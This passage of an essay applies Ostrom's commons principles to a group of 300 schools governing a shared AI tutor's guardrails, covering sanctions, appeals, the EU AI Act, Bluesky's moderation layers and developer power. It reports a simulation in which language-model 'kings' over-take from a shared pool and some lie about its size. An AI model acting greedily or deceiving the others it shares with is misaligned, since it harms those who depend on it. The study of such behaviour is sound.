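Punishing a whole school for one pupil would give the school a strong reason to supervise its pupils. Japanese villages relied on similar pressure, since an offender's household and neighbours shared his disgrace. McKean notes that enforcing rules this way takes very few resources but victimises innocent people. The schools can avoid most of that harm by restricting only the permission that somebody misused. A suspended school can lose its vote, but the shared rules should still protect its pupils.

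Existing AI commons rarely have these middle steps, according to Garrido-Merchán, who rated how well developed various governance functions are for each kind of shared AI resource. Graduated sanctions were one of the two weakest areas, because communities can do little to free-riders except exclude them. In federated learning, for instance, where several organisations train a model together without pooling their data, the only way to respond to a member who misbehaves is to exclude them. The ratings are his own judgement on a four-point scale, which he calls "a map, not a measurement".

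### Wikipedia's warnings and blocks

Wikipedia shows that a large online community can use graduated penalties. Someone who vandalises an article on the English-language Wikipedia usually first receives a polite message, in case the edit was a mistake. Later messages are firmer, and the last one threatens a block. If the vandalism continues, an administrator (a volunteer with extra powers) can block the account from editing, often for a day or two at first and for longer after further offences. Administrators can skip steps in serious cases and block an account indefinitely if its owner uses it only for vandalism.

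An administrator can also block someone from editing a single article they keep fighting over, while leaving the rest of Wikipedia open to them. A blocked editor can usually appeal on their own discussion page, where a different administrator reviews the case. Wikipedia's policy is that blocks should prevent further damage, not punish.

Wikipedia's filters are fairly similar to guardrails because they stop some harmful edits before anyone sees them, but Wikipedia still needs blocks for people who keep trying. It can safely begin with a mild warning because other editors can undo almost any bad edit within seconds. The schools could restore an earlier version of a badly worded rule just as easily, but they could not undo dangerous advice that a pupil had already followed.

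On Wikipedia, blocking a shared internet address can also affect people who broke no rules. When pupils vandalise articles from a school computer without logging in, administrators may block the school's address, and other pupils there can no longer edit without an account. Blocking an account avoids this problem, but the vandal may open another one.

### Letting permissions grow

A ban only deters people who would lose something by starting again. Schools would, but an individual who can open a new account loses almost nothing. This also weakens every earlier step, such as a warning, because those steps rely on the threat of a worse penalty.

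The group could reverse the design, so that new members start with few permissions and gain more as they build a good record. English-language Wikipedia uses a simple version of this, in which a new account normally has to be four days old and have made ten edits before it can change lightly protected articles. For some of the most disputed subjects, editors need 30 days and 500 edits.

Suppose wider permissions are worth 5 units a month to a user and take six months to earn. A banned user who opens a new account then loses 30 units while waiting to earn them again. If the group detects half of all misuse and bans those responsible, the expected loss from misuse is 15 units, enough to deter anyone who would gain less than that. But every honest newcomer also loses 30 units while waiting, so a group with many newcomers and little misuse would do better with a shorter wait.

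A good record can also be misleading. A school that has used the tutor only for arithmetic has not shown that it can supervise medical questions, and a patient attacker could behave well for six months. The schools could reduce both problems by granting each permission separately, after a trial with one class.

The same idea works for rules as well as people. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) applies Ostrom's work to notes that several AI agents share and reuse. An agent can keep a note to itself, but the note needs evidence and explicit approval before other agents rely on it. Cuadros and colleagues saw the need for this when three false entries stayed in a system's automatic memory file until somebody audited it. They describe only one system and don't compare it with others, so they cannot show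 that the approval step reduces errors.

A new guardrail could similarly start in the school that proposed it, move to ten volunteers and reach all 300 schools only if it caused few problems. This would protect the group even from a contributor with a false identity, because the rule is tested regardless of who proposed it.

### The thirty men in the closed reserve

A patrol in Hirano once found thirty villagers, including the heads of some leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables in a closed part of the commons. They believed the headman had set the opening day too late and that they would lose their crops if they waited. The patrol was too junior to handle this and reported it to the village leaders, who had the offenders make a donation to the village school.

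The donation settled the offence, but whether the date was wrong remained an open question. Ostrom's sixth principle, dispute settlement, covers both questions. Even a simple rule can cause disagreement, such as one that requires each farmer to send one person for one day to clean the canals. Ostrom asks whether a nine-year-old would count, or whether four hours make a day. If one family sends a child and nobody objects, other families will feel foolish for sending their strongest workers, and soon only children and old people will turn up.

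The schools' rule against writing graded homework is just as open to argument. One teacher may regard a practice essay as harmless, while another says it counts towards the final mark. A guard model cannot settle this from the rule's wording, because the schools have not yet decided whether practice essays count as graded homework.

### A court that meets on Thursdays

Valencia's farmers have long had a court for irrigation disputes. Fairén Guillén writes in *The Oral and Efficient Process Before the Thousand-Year-Old the Valencian Water Tribunal* that James I of Aragon recognised it after conquering the city in the thirteenth century. The court still meets outside the cathedral on Thursdays at noon, and Visit Valencia's *The Tribunal of Waters* lists sessions until 17 December 2026.

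The Tribunal de las Aguas describes its court procedure in *Operation*. A canal guard summons the accused farmer for the following Thursday. The judges are the syndics who supervise the guards, one from each of eight canals. The guard or complainant speaks first, and then the accused replies. Nobody uses lawyers or written documents, but either side can call witnesses or ask the judges to inspect the canal. The judges decide on the spot, and nobody can appeal.

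To guard against favouritism, the syndic of the canal involved takes no part in the decision, and syndics from the opposite bank of the river propose the verdict. The court can also try canal employees and syndics. It decides whether the accused is guilty, but the canal's written rules set the penalty and the canal's syndic enforces it.

The court says it has never had to try anyone in their absence. The farmers have good reasons to attend, because hearings are close by and take little time, and the judges understand irrigation.

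The schools could copy much of this. A panel of three people from uninvolved schools, drawn by lot, could meet online every week. It could run the disputed message through the guard model again and compare the result with the rule, much as the court inspects a canal. The main difference is that Valencia's court sits in a public square, while the panel would have to hear cases about pupils in private and publish only the rule, the decision and the reasons. It should probably allow one appeal against a ban.

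The number of cases could be a problem. At 200 false refusals per school, there would be 60,000 a month. If schools disputed 1 per cent of them and each case took 15 minutes to review, one person would need 150 hours a month, about a full-time job, and a panel of three would need 450 hours in total. Many cases would involve the same faulty wording, however, so the panel could decide one and apply the result to the rest. Keeping old rulings and rejected proposals on record, as Cuadros and colleagues recommend for shared memory, would help schools avoid repeating the same argument every term.

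### Which disputes need a hearing

Many apparent disputes are only conflicts between rules, like the earlier one between reporting self-harm and keeping sessions private. The schools can agree on an exception without a hearing, because nobody has done anything wrong.

A hearing is useful when people disagree about what happened, what a rule means or who should bear the consequences. In the earlier example of the humiliating story, the boy's school might blame a loosened setting, while the writer's school might say the tutor ignored its rules. The panel could check the logs, hear both schools and decide whether to restrict the setting. It should also hear complaints from people outside the group, as Valencia's court can try outsiders who damage the canals.

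The panel would have no such power over the developer or its fixed rules, even though the developer acts as the most powerful official. In Valencia, by contrast, officials answer to the same court as the farmers.

### Appealing to the developer

OpenAI and Anthropic both let users appeal account suspensions, but the company that wrote and enforced the rule also decides the appeal. If the assistant refuses a harmless question, the user can usually send feedback but has no right to a ruling on the refusal. A large customer, such as a group of 300 schools, may get more attention through its account manager, but that depends on its bargaining power.

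European law gives people stronger rights against online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes someone's post or suspends their account must offer a free internal appeal, and it cannot leave the appeal decision entirely to software. The user can also take the case, at little or no cost, to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decision does not bind the platform.

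The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. This suggests that an outside reviewer catches many errors that a company's own appeal process misses. It does not mean that half of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case.

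AI assistants mostly seem to fall outside this system. The rights apply to online platforms, which store what users post and show it to the public, whereas a pupil's conversation with an AI tutor is private. The EU's decision to regulate ChatGPT more strictly does not obviously change this, because it is based on ChatGPT's search function, and the rules on dispute bodies do not cover search engines. A service on which users publish AI-generated material would be more likely to be covered.

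The schools could ask for similar rights in their contract. The developer would agree to give reasons for any suspension, let an independent reviewer examine it, and publicly explain any decision to reject the reviewer's advice. Ninety days would be too long for a school whose pupils use the tutor every day. Mushkani's Prompt Commons, the Montréal experiment with shared prompts, set a target of 72 hours for appeals.

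Even 72 hours is too long for a biology teacher in the middle of a lesson. For rules with little safety risk, the schools could let the teacher release a blocked answer herself and have the panel review the rule afterwards.

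## The developer's power to overrule, and rules in layers

The schools can hold binding votes, elect an appeal panel and hire their own reviewers, but the developer can still overrule all of them. Ostrom's seventh principle concerns this kind of dependence. In most of the commons that lasted, outside governments did not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.

One of Ostrom's examples was inshore fishing, where local fishers often make rules about who may fish in which spot and with what gear. If officials give these rules even minimal recognition, the fishers can often enforce them without help. But any fisher who dislikes a local rule can ask an official to overturn it if officials insist that only the government makes rules. The review of 77 cases found only modest support for this principle.

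### Owner, guard and lawmaker

The governments in Ostrom's cases mostly stood outside the commons. Törbel's villagers ran the alp themselves, so the authorities could respect their rules by doing nothing. An AI developer can't do the same, because the schools' tutor depends on it to operate. The developer owns the model, runs the software that enforces the rules and can rewrite its terms for every customer at once. It also earns money from the schools' use, whereas a government that tolerates a village's grazing rules usually has no direct stake in the pasture.

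Overruling is also much easier for a developer than for a government. A government that wants to abolish grazing rules has to send officials up the mountain and may have to defend its decision in court or at the next election, whereas a developer can change one setting, and the schools may not notice for weeks.

English manors are a closer comparison. The lord owned the land, his court made the rules, and he often grazed his own animals. Commons survived for centuries under these conditions, so a shared resource can last even when its users depend on an owner. But commoners had customary rights that the lord could not simply cancel, and enclosing a common against their wishes often took an Act of Parliament. The schools rely largely on their contract for this kind of protection.

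Garrido-Merchán treats the seventh principle as a matter of legal recognition, for example whether the law lets people govern AI resources through trusts and cooperatives. That is too narrow for guardrails, because the developer could still switch off the schools' rule set even if the schools registered a cooperative.

### Why the developer should keep some of this power

A group's decisions can harm outsiders who had no vote. For example, the schools could vote unanimously to let the tutor explain how to grow a dangerous virus, which might kill people outside the schools.

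Fixed rules also protect people inside the group from those who vote on their behalf. For example, a head teacher worried about the school's reputation might want the tutor to stop giving pupils a helpline number, and the pupils who need it have no vote either.

A developer can also act faster than the schools. Pupils at the 300 schools send about 100,000 messages a day. If somebody publishes a wording that gets past a safety rule, and the schools need two weeks to vote on a correction, pupils will send about 1.4 million messages in that time. The developer may already have seen the same trick at another customer.

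Finally, a company has to obey the law even if its users would vote against it. In August 2025 an age-check law took effect in Mississippi. Bluesky (2026) reports that the company had not yet built the systems it needed to comply, so it blocked its social network in the whole state, although it thought the law was a barrier to free speech. By December it could let adults in again.

### What the law asks of developers and of schools

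The European Union's main law on the subject is the AI Act. It separates providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. In the example, the developer is the provider and the schools are deployers. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the examples come from the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

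| Rule | The developer | The schools | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in education | May not sell a tutor for this purpose | May not use one | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | Must comply | Normally unaffected | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | May not sell a system without adequate safeguards | May not use one for this | December 2026 |
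| Rules for high-risk uses, such as scoring exams | Carries most duties | Carry lighter duties, or the developer's if they change the system enough | December 2027 |

The ban on sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. Its wording, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers both supplying and using a system that makes them. Providers need technical safeguards such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026) adds that these providers include makers of general image tools, if people could foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned material with them.

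In effect, the law now requires some developers to run a particular guardrail. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €700 million, far more than it could earn from 300 schools. If the tutor can make images, the developer would have to keep this guardrail even if all 300 schools voted against it.

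Developers of general-purpose models also answer to the European Commission. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Customers can also take on a provider's duties by selling the system under their own brand, modifying it substantially, or putting it to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). An exception for biology lessons seems far from any of these. But if the schools turned the tutor into a system for marking entrance exams, they could become responsible for it as if they had built it. Those rules don't apply until December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late, as the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) explains.

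The law therefore justifies some fixed rules, but a developer may have many others. No rule in the table requires a tutor to refuse a biology question about heroin.

Bluesky's figures suggest that direct government demands can account for only a small part of moderation. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes separate moderation services that the company runs for five countries to meet official demands, and that users there cannot adjust. These services had issued 115 labels in total, while Bluesky's main service applied 18.3 million in 2025. The main service also removes illegal material, so 115 understates the law's influence. Still, most of the 18.3 million labels marked sexual content, which is generally legal and adults can choose to see.

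A developer could mark each fixed rule as a legal requirement, a safety decision or a business decision. The schools would then know which rules they could reasonably ask the developer to change.

### A boss and a king

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, May 2026) simulated groups in which one member has more power than the rest. Four copies of the same language model shared a pool worth $120. Whatever they left in it doubled after each round, up to $120, so together they could take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed. The game lasted at most 12 rounds.

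In the basic version, all four chose at the same time and could take up to $30 each. In the second, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" chose last and could take everything that remained. In the fourth, the king also told the others how much was in the pool, and could lie. Borah ran each version five times per model. For the six models in the main results, the pool survived as follows.

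| Version | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Four equals | 27 |
| Boss with a limit | 14 |
| King without a limit | 7 |
| King who could also lie | 4 |

Five other models followed the same overall pattern. The effect of the limit was clearest with GPT-5, whose pool survived all five runs with a boss and none of the runs with a king.

The greedy kings also hurt themselves. Each player earned a third of what it took and a quarter of what everyone left. A king that took the last $60 earned $20 instead of the $15 it would have earned by leaving it, but destroyed a pool that could have paid out in every later round.

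Borah based the game on a 2011 experiment by Ostrom and the economists James Cox and James Walker, in which people played a single round. The 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round of the simulation, AI kings took an average of $12.60 to $72.60, depending on the model.

These results show very little about companies. The agents could not talk, punish anyone or leave, whereas a developer faces competitors, contracts and regulators. A developer also doesn't make money by emptying a pool after its customers have taken their share. The evidence about AI agents is limited too, because five runs are few and Borah used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. One model's five runs with a king all ended in the same round with the same earnings.

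The simulation illustrates why people who depend on someone powerful want written limits. GPT-4o's kings held back enough for the pool to survive all five runs, but the other players had no way to force them to.

### Putting limits on the developer

The simplest way to limit the developer's power is a contract, in which it could promise to leave the 60 shared rules alone unless the law or an urgent danger requires a change. A published policy is weaker because the company that wrote it can rewrite it, as Facebook did when it ended its user votes. Going to court over a broken contract is slow, so the schools and the developer could agree on compensation in advance, such as a month's fees for every unannounced change.

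The developer could easily use the exception for urgent danger to get around the promise. An emergency change could therefore take effect at once but lapse after 30 days unless the developer has explained it and an independent arbitrator has accepted the explanation.

Even notifying users of moderation decisions takes work. Until October 2026, Bluesky emailed users only about its most serious decisions, such as removing a post. It usually sent no message when it labelled a post as adult content, according to *Introducing the moderation inbox* (Rodericks, 2026). It also could not contact people whose accounts were on independent servers. Its app now has an inbox where users can see the decisions about them and appeal most of these.

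The schools would need similar notices of rule changes. Bluesky spent six months revising its guidelines in 2025 and received more than 14,000 comments, but the company made the final decision.

Independent bodies can do more if the company has agreed in advance to obey them. Meta set up an Oversight Board in 2020 and promised to follow its rulings on individual posts, but not its policy recommendations. The schools would need an arbitrator with power over the rules themselves. The European Commission has far more power over a developer than any arbitrator would, but its task is to enforce the AI Act, and it would probably have no reason to intervene if a developer deleted the biology exception.

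### Leaving with a copy of the rules

The schools' best protection may be the ability to leave. Suppose moving to another developer costs a school €1,200 and the school plans two years ahead. It will put up with any change that costs it less than €50 a month. If good preparation cuts the cost of moving to €240, that limit falls to €10 a month. A developer that knows this has to be more careful, even if no school ever leaves.

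Sixty written rules make a short document that is easy to take elsewhere. The schools would also need their test messages, past rulings and change log, and the contract should guarantee them copies. Another guard model may interpret the same wording differently, so the schools would have to retest every rule. At 110 messages per rule, software could run all 6,600 tests in a day, but people would then have to fix the rules that no longer worked.

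None of this helps if every developer has the same fixed rules. Even then, the schools could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because no company can change or withdraw their copy. But they would have to replace the developer's safety work themselves, and people who want to remove the safeguards can switch too.

The law would still apply to them. Alexandersson points out that the AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover banned systems. Someone who modifies an open model and offers a finished system for making the banned images may fall under the ban, but it is less clear whether someone who only distributes the model would. If the 300 schools built their own tutor, they would probably take on a provider's duties.

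Small groups would struggle to do this legal work alone. Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025), in *Bluesky Community Guidelines Input*, raised the same problem for social media, where every small moderation service might have to respond separately to the same legal demands. They asked Bluesky to offer a "presumptively legal" collection of posts, leaving out only what the company had a legal reason to remove, so that others could apply their own rules to it. They admitted that this would be hard and that Bluesky could never guarantee that every post was legal.

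In a similar service for guardrails, an organisation with lawyers would keep up to date a set of rules that covers only legal requirements. Groups of schools could add their own rules to it without having to accept a developer's other preferences.

### Authority from above and from below

Ostrom's eighth principle, nesting small units inside larger ones, had the weakest support in the review of 77 cases, but the idea is useful for a group as large as 300 schools.

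Ostrom describes a federation of nine irrigation associations in the northern Philippines. They shared a dam of brush, sand and stone that floods could destroy several times a year, and no association could rebuild it alone. Each association contributed workers and materials to the dam and continued to run its own canals. The federation got its authority over the dam work from its members.

Customisable assistants also have layers, but authority flows the other way, from the developer down to businesses and end users. The layers let people adapt rules to local needs, but they match the nesting in Principle 8 mostly in form, because the developer can withdraw any of these permissions and the people below have no say over the limits above them.

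### What Bluesky's users do with their freedom

Bluesky combines a compulsory layer of moderation, built into its app, with optional layers. Bluesky (2024) announced that people could run additional moderation services, called labelers, and subscribe to them. Labelers mark posts as, for example, rude or satirical. Subscribers choose whether the app hides posts with a given label, shows a warning or ignores the label.

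Bluesky removes illegal material, such as images of child abuse, from the underlying infrastructure. According to its description of the system, people who dislike the app's built-in rules can switch to another app on the same network without losing their contacts.

The built-in service leaves many harmful posts for the optional layers to catch. Singh and colleagues agreed with 84 per cent of the service's labels, but in a random sample of 1,000 posts, it had caught only 22 per cent of those they considered harmful.

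*Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) measured how people used these options in April 2025, when Bluesky had 34 million users. It found 307 active labelers. Community labelers had produced 34.5 million labels, nearly three times as many as the official labelers. It is unclear how many people saw them, because subscriptions to labelers are private.

Subscriptions to blocklists are public. Anyone can publish a list of accounts, and the app hides those accounts from everyone who subscribes. Sokoto and colleagues found 39,589 lists, but more than half had no subscribers, and only 2.5 per cent of users subscribed to any. The 100 most popular lists, created by 79 people, reached 66 per cent of all subscribers. Elsewhere they report that about 30 lists reached 70 per cent. The two figures cannot both be right, but either way a few people choose which accounts to hide from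 most subscribers.

Mistakes on shared blocklists spread quickly, because subscribers automatically block any account that the list's owner adds later. Nearly a third of the accounts on these lists had never posted anything, and some of those accounts were on anti-spam lists.

Custom feeds, which select posts on a subject, are just as uneven. The median feed had 3 subscribers, and only 0.2 per cent had more than 1,000, according to *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026).

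Optional layers therefore give everyone a choice that few people use. Schools might use it more than individuals do, but they would probably still rely on a few popular sets of rules. So the people who write those sets should answer to the schools that use them.

Blacksky, which began as a feed for Black users on Bluesky, went further and built its own app and infrastructure because it wanted more control over moderation. Its members vote on policies and features, and many of its moderation labels came from their votes and suggestions, according to *Blacksky Isn't Just Another Bluesky. Here's the Difference* (Rando, 2026). They can still talk to people who use Bluesky's app. The article is Blacksky's own promotional account, and it puts the community at more than 3 million but does not give voter turnout.

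Blacksky shows that a group can organise itself and make its own rules without becoming isolated, but it does not govern Bluesky's app. A federation like the one in the Philippines would also need a joint body that its members control.

### Which rule belongs to which layer

A sensible starting point is to give each rule to the lowest layer that includes everyone it affects.

| Layer | Examples | What lower layers may change |
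|---|---|---|
| Law | No sexual images of real people without consent | They may only be stricter |
| Developer | No help with making weapons; defences against known tricks | They may only be stricter |
| All 300 schools | No humiliating stories about real pupils; the order in which reviewers test proposals | They may be stricter about stories, but cannot change the order |
| District | Which child-protection official the tutor alerts when a pupil mentions self-harm | A school may add its own contact |
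| School | Violence in *Macbeth*; heroin in biology | A teacher may make an exception for a lesson |

It is harder to say whether schools or the district should set the rules for graded homework. If each school marks its own pupils and nobody compares results between schools, each school can decide how much help the tutor gives. If pupils from 15 schools in a district compete for the same college places, a school that allows more help gives its pupils an unfair advantage, so the district should decide.

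The law differs between countries, so it isn't a single layer at the top. Bluesky had to build separate age checks for different places and had checked about 365,000 accounts by the end of 2025, three-quarters of them in the United Kingdom. If the 300 schools are in several countries, the ban on emotion recognition will bind those in the EU but perhaps not the others. The shared set would need versions for different countries, and the schools should not all have to follow the strictest country's law.

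Layers can also make a tutor too cautious, because false refusals add up across layers as they do across rules. Lower layers therefore need to be able to loosen some rules as well as tighten them. The developer could safely allow this for a rule on literature, but not for one on weapons.

Voting in layers can let a minority impose a rule on everyone. Suppose the 300 schools form 20 districts of 15, each district has one vote, and a simple majority decides at both levels. Eight schools can then decide their district's vote, and 11 districts can pass a joint rule, so 88 schools, or 29 per cent, could bind all 300. The schools can avoid this by letting districts decide district matters and counting every school's vote directly on joint rules.

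The same table could describe permissions that the developer grants or a federation that the schools set up themselves. The difference matters when the developer and the schools disagree. Suppose the developer decides that its tutor will no longer discuss drugs with anyone under 18. If the schools have only permissions, they lose the biology exception immediately, however many of them supported it. A federation with its own contract could demand notice, ask whether a law required the change, go to the arbitrator, or try its 60 rules on another model. It might still lose, and it should lose if a new law did require the change.
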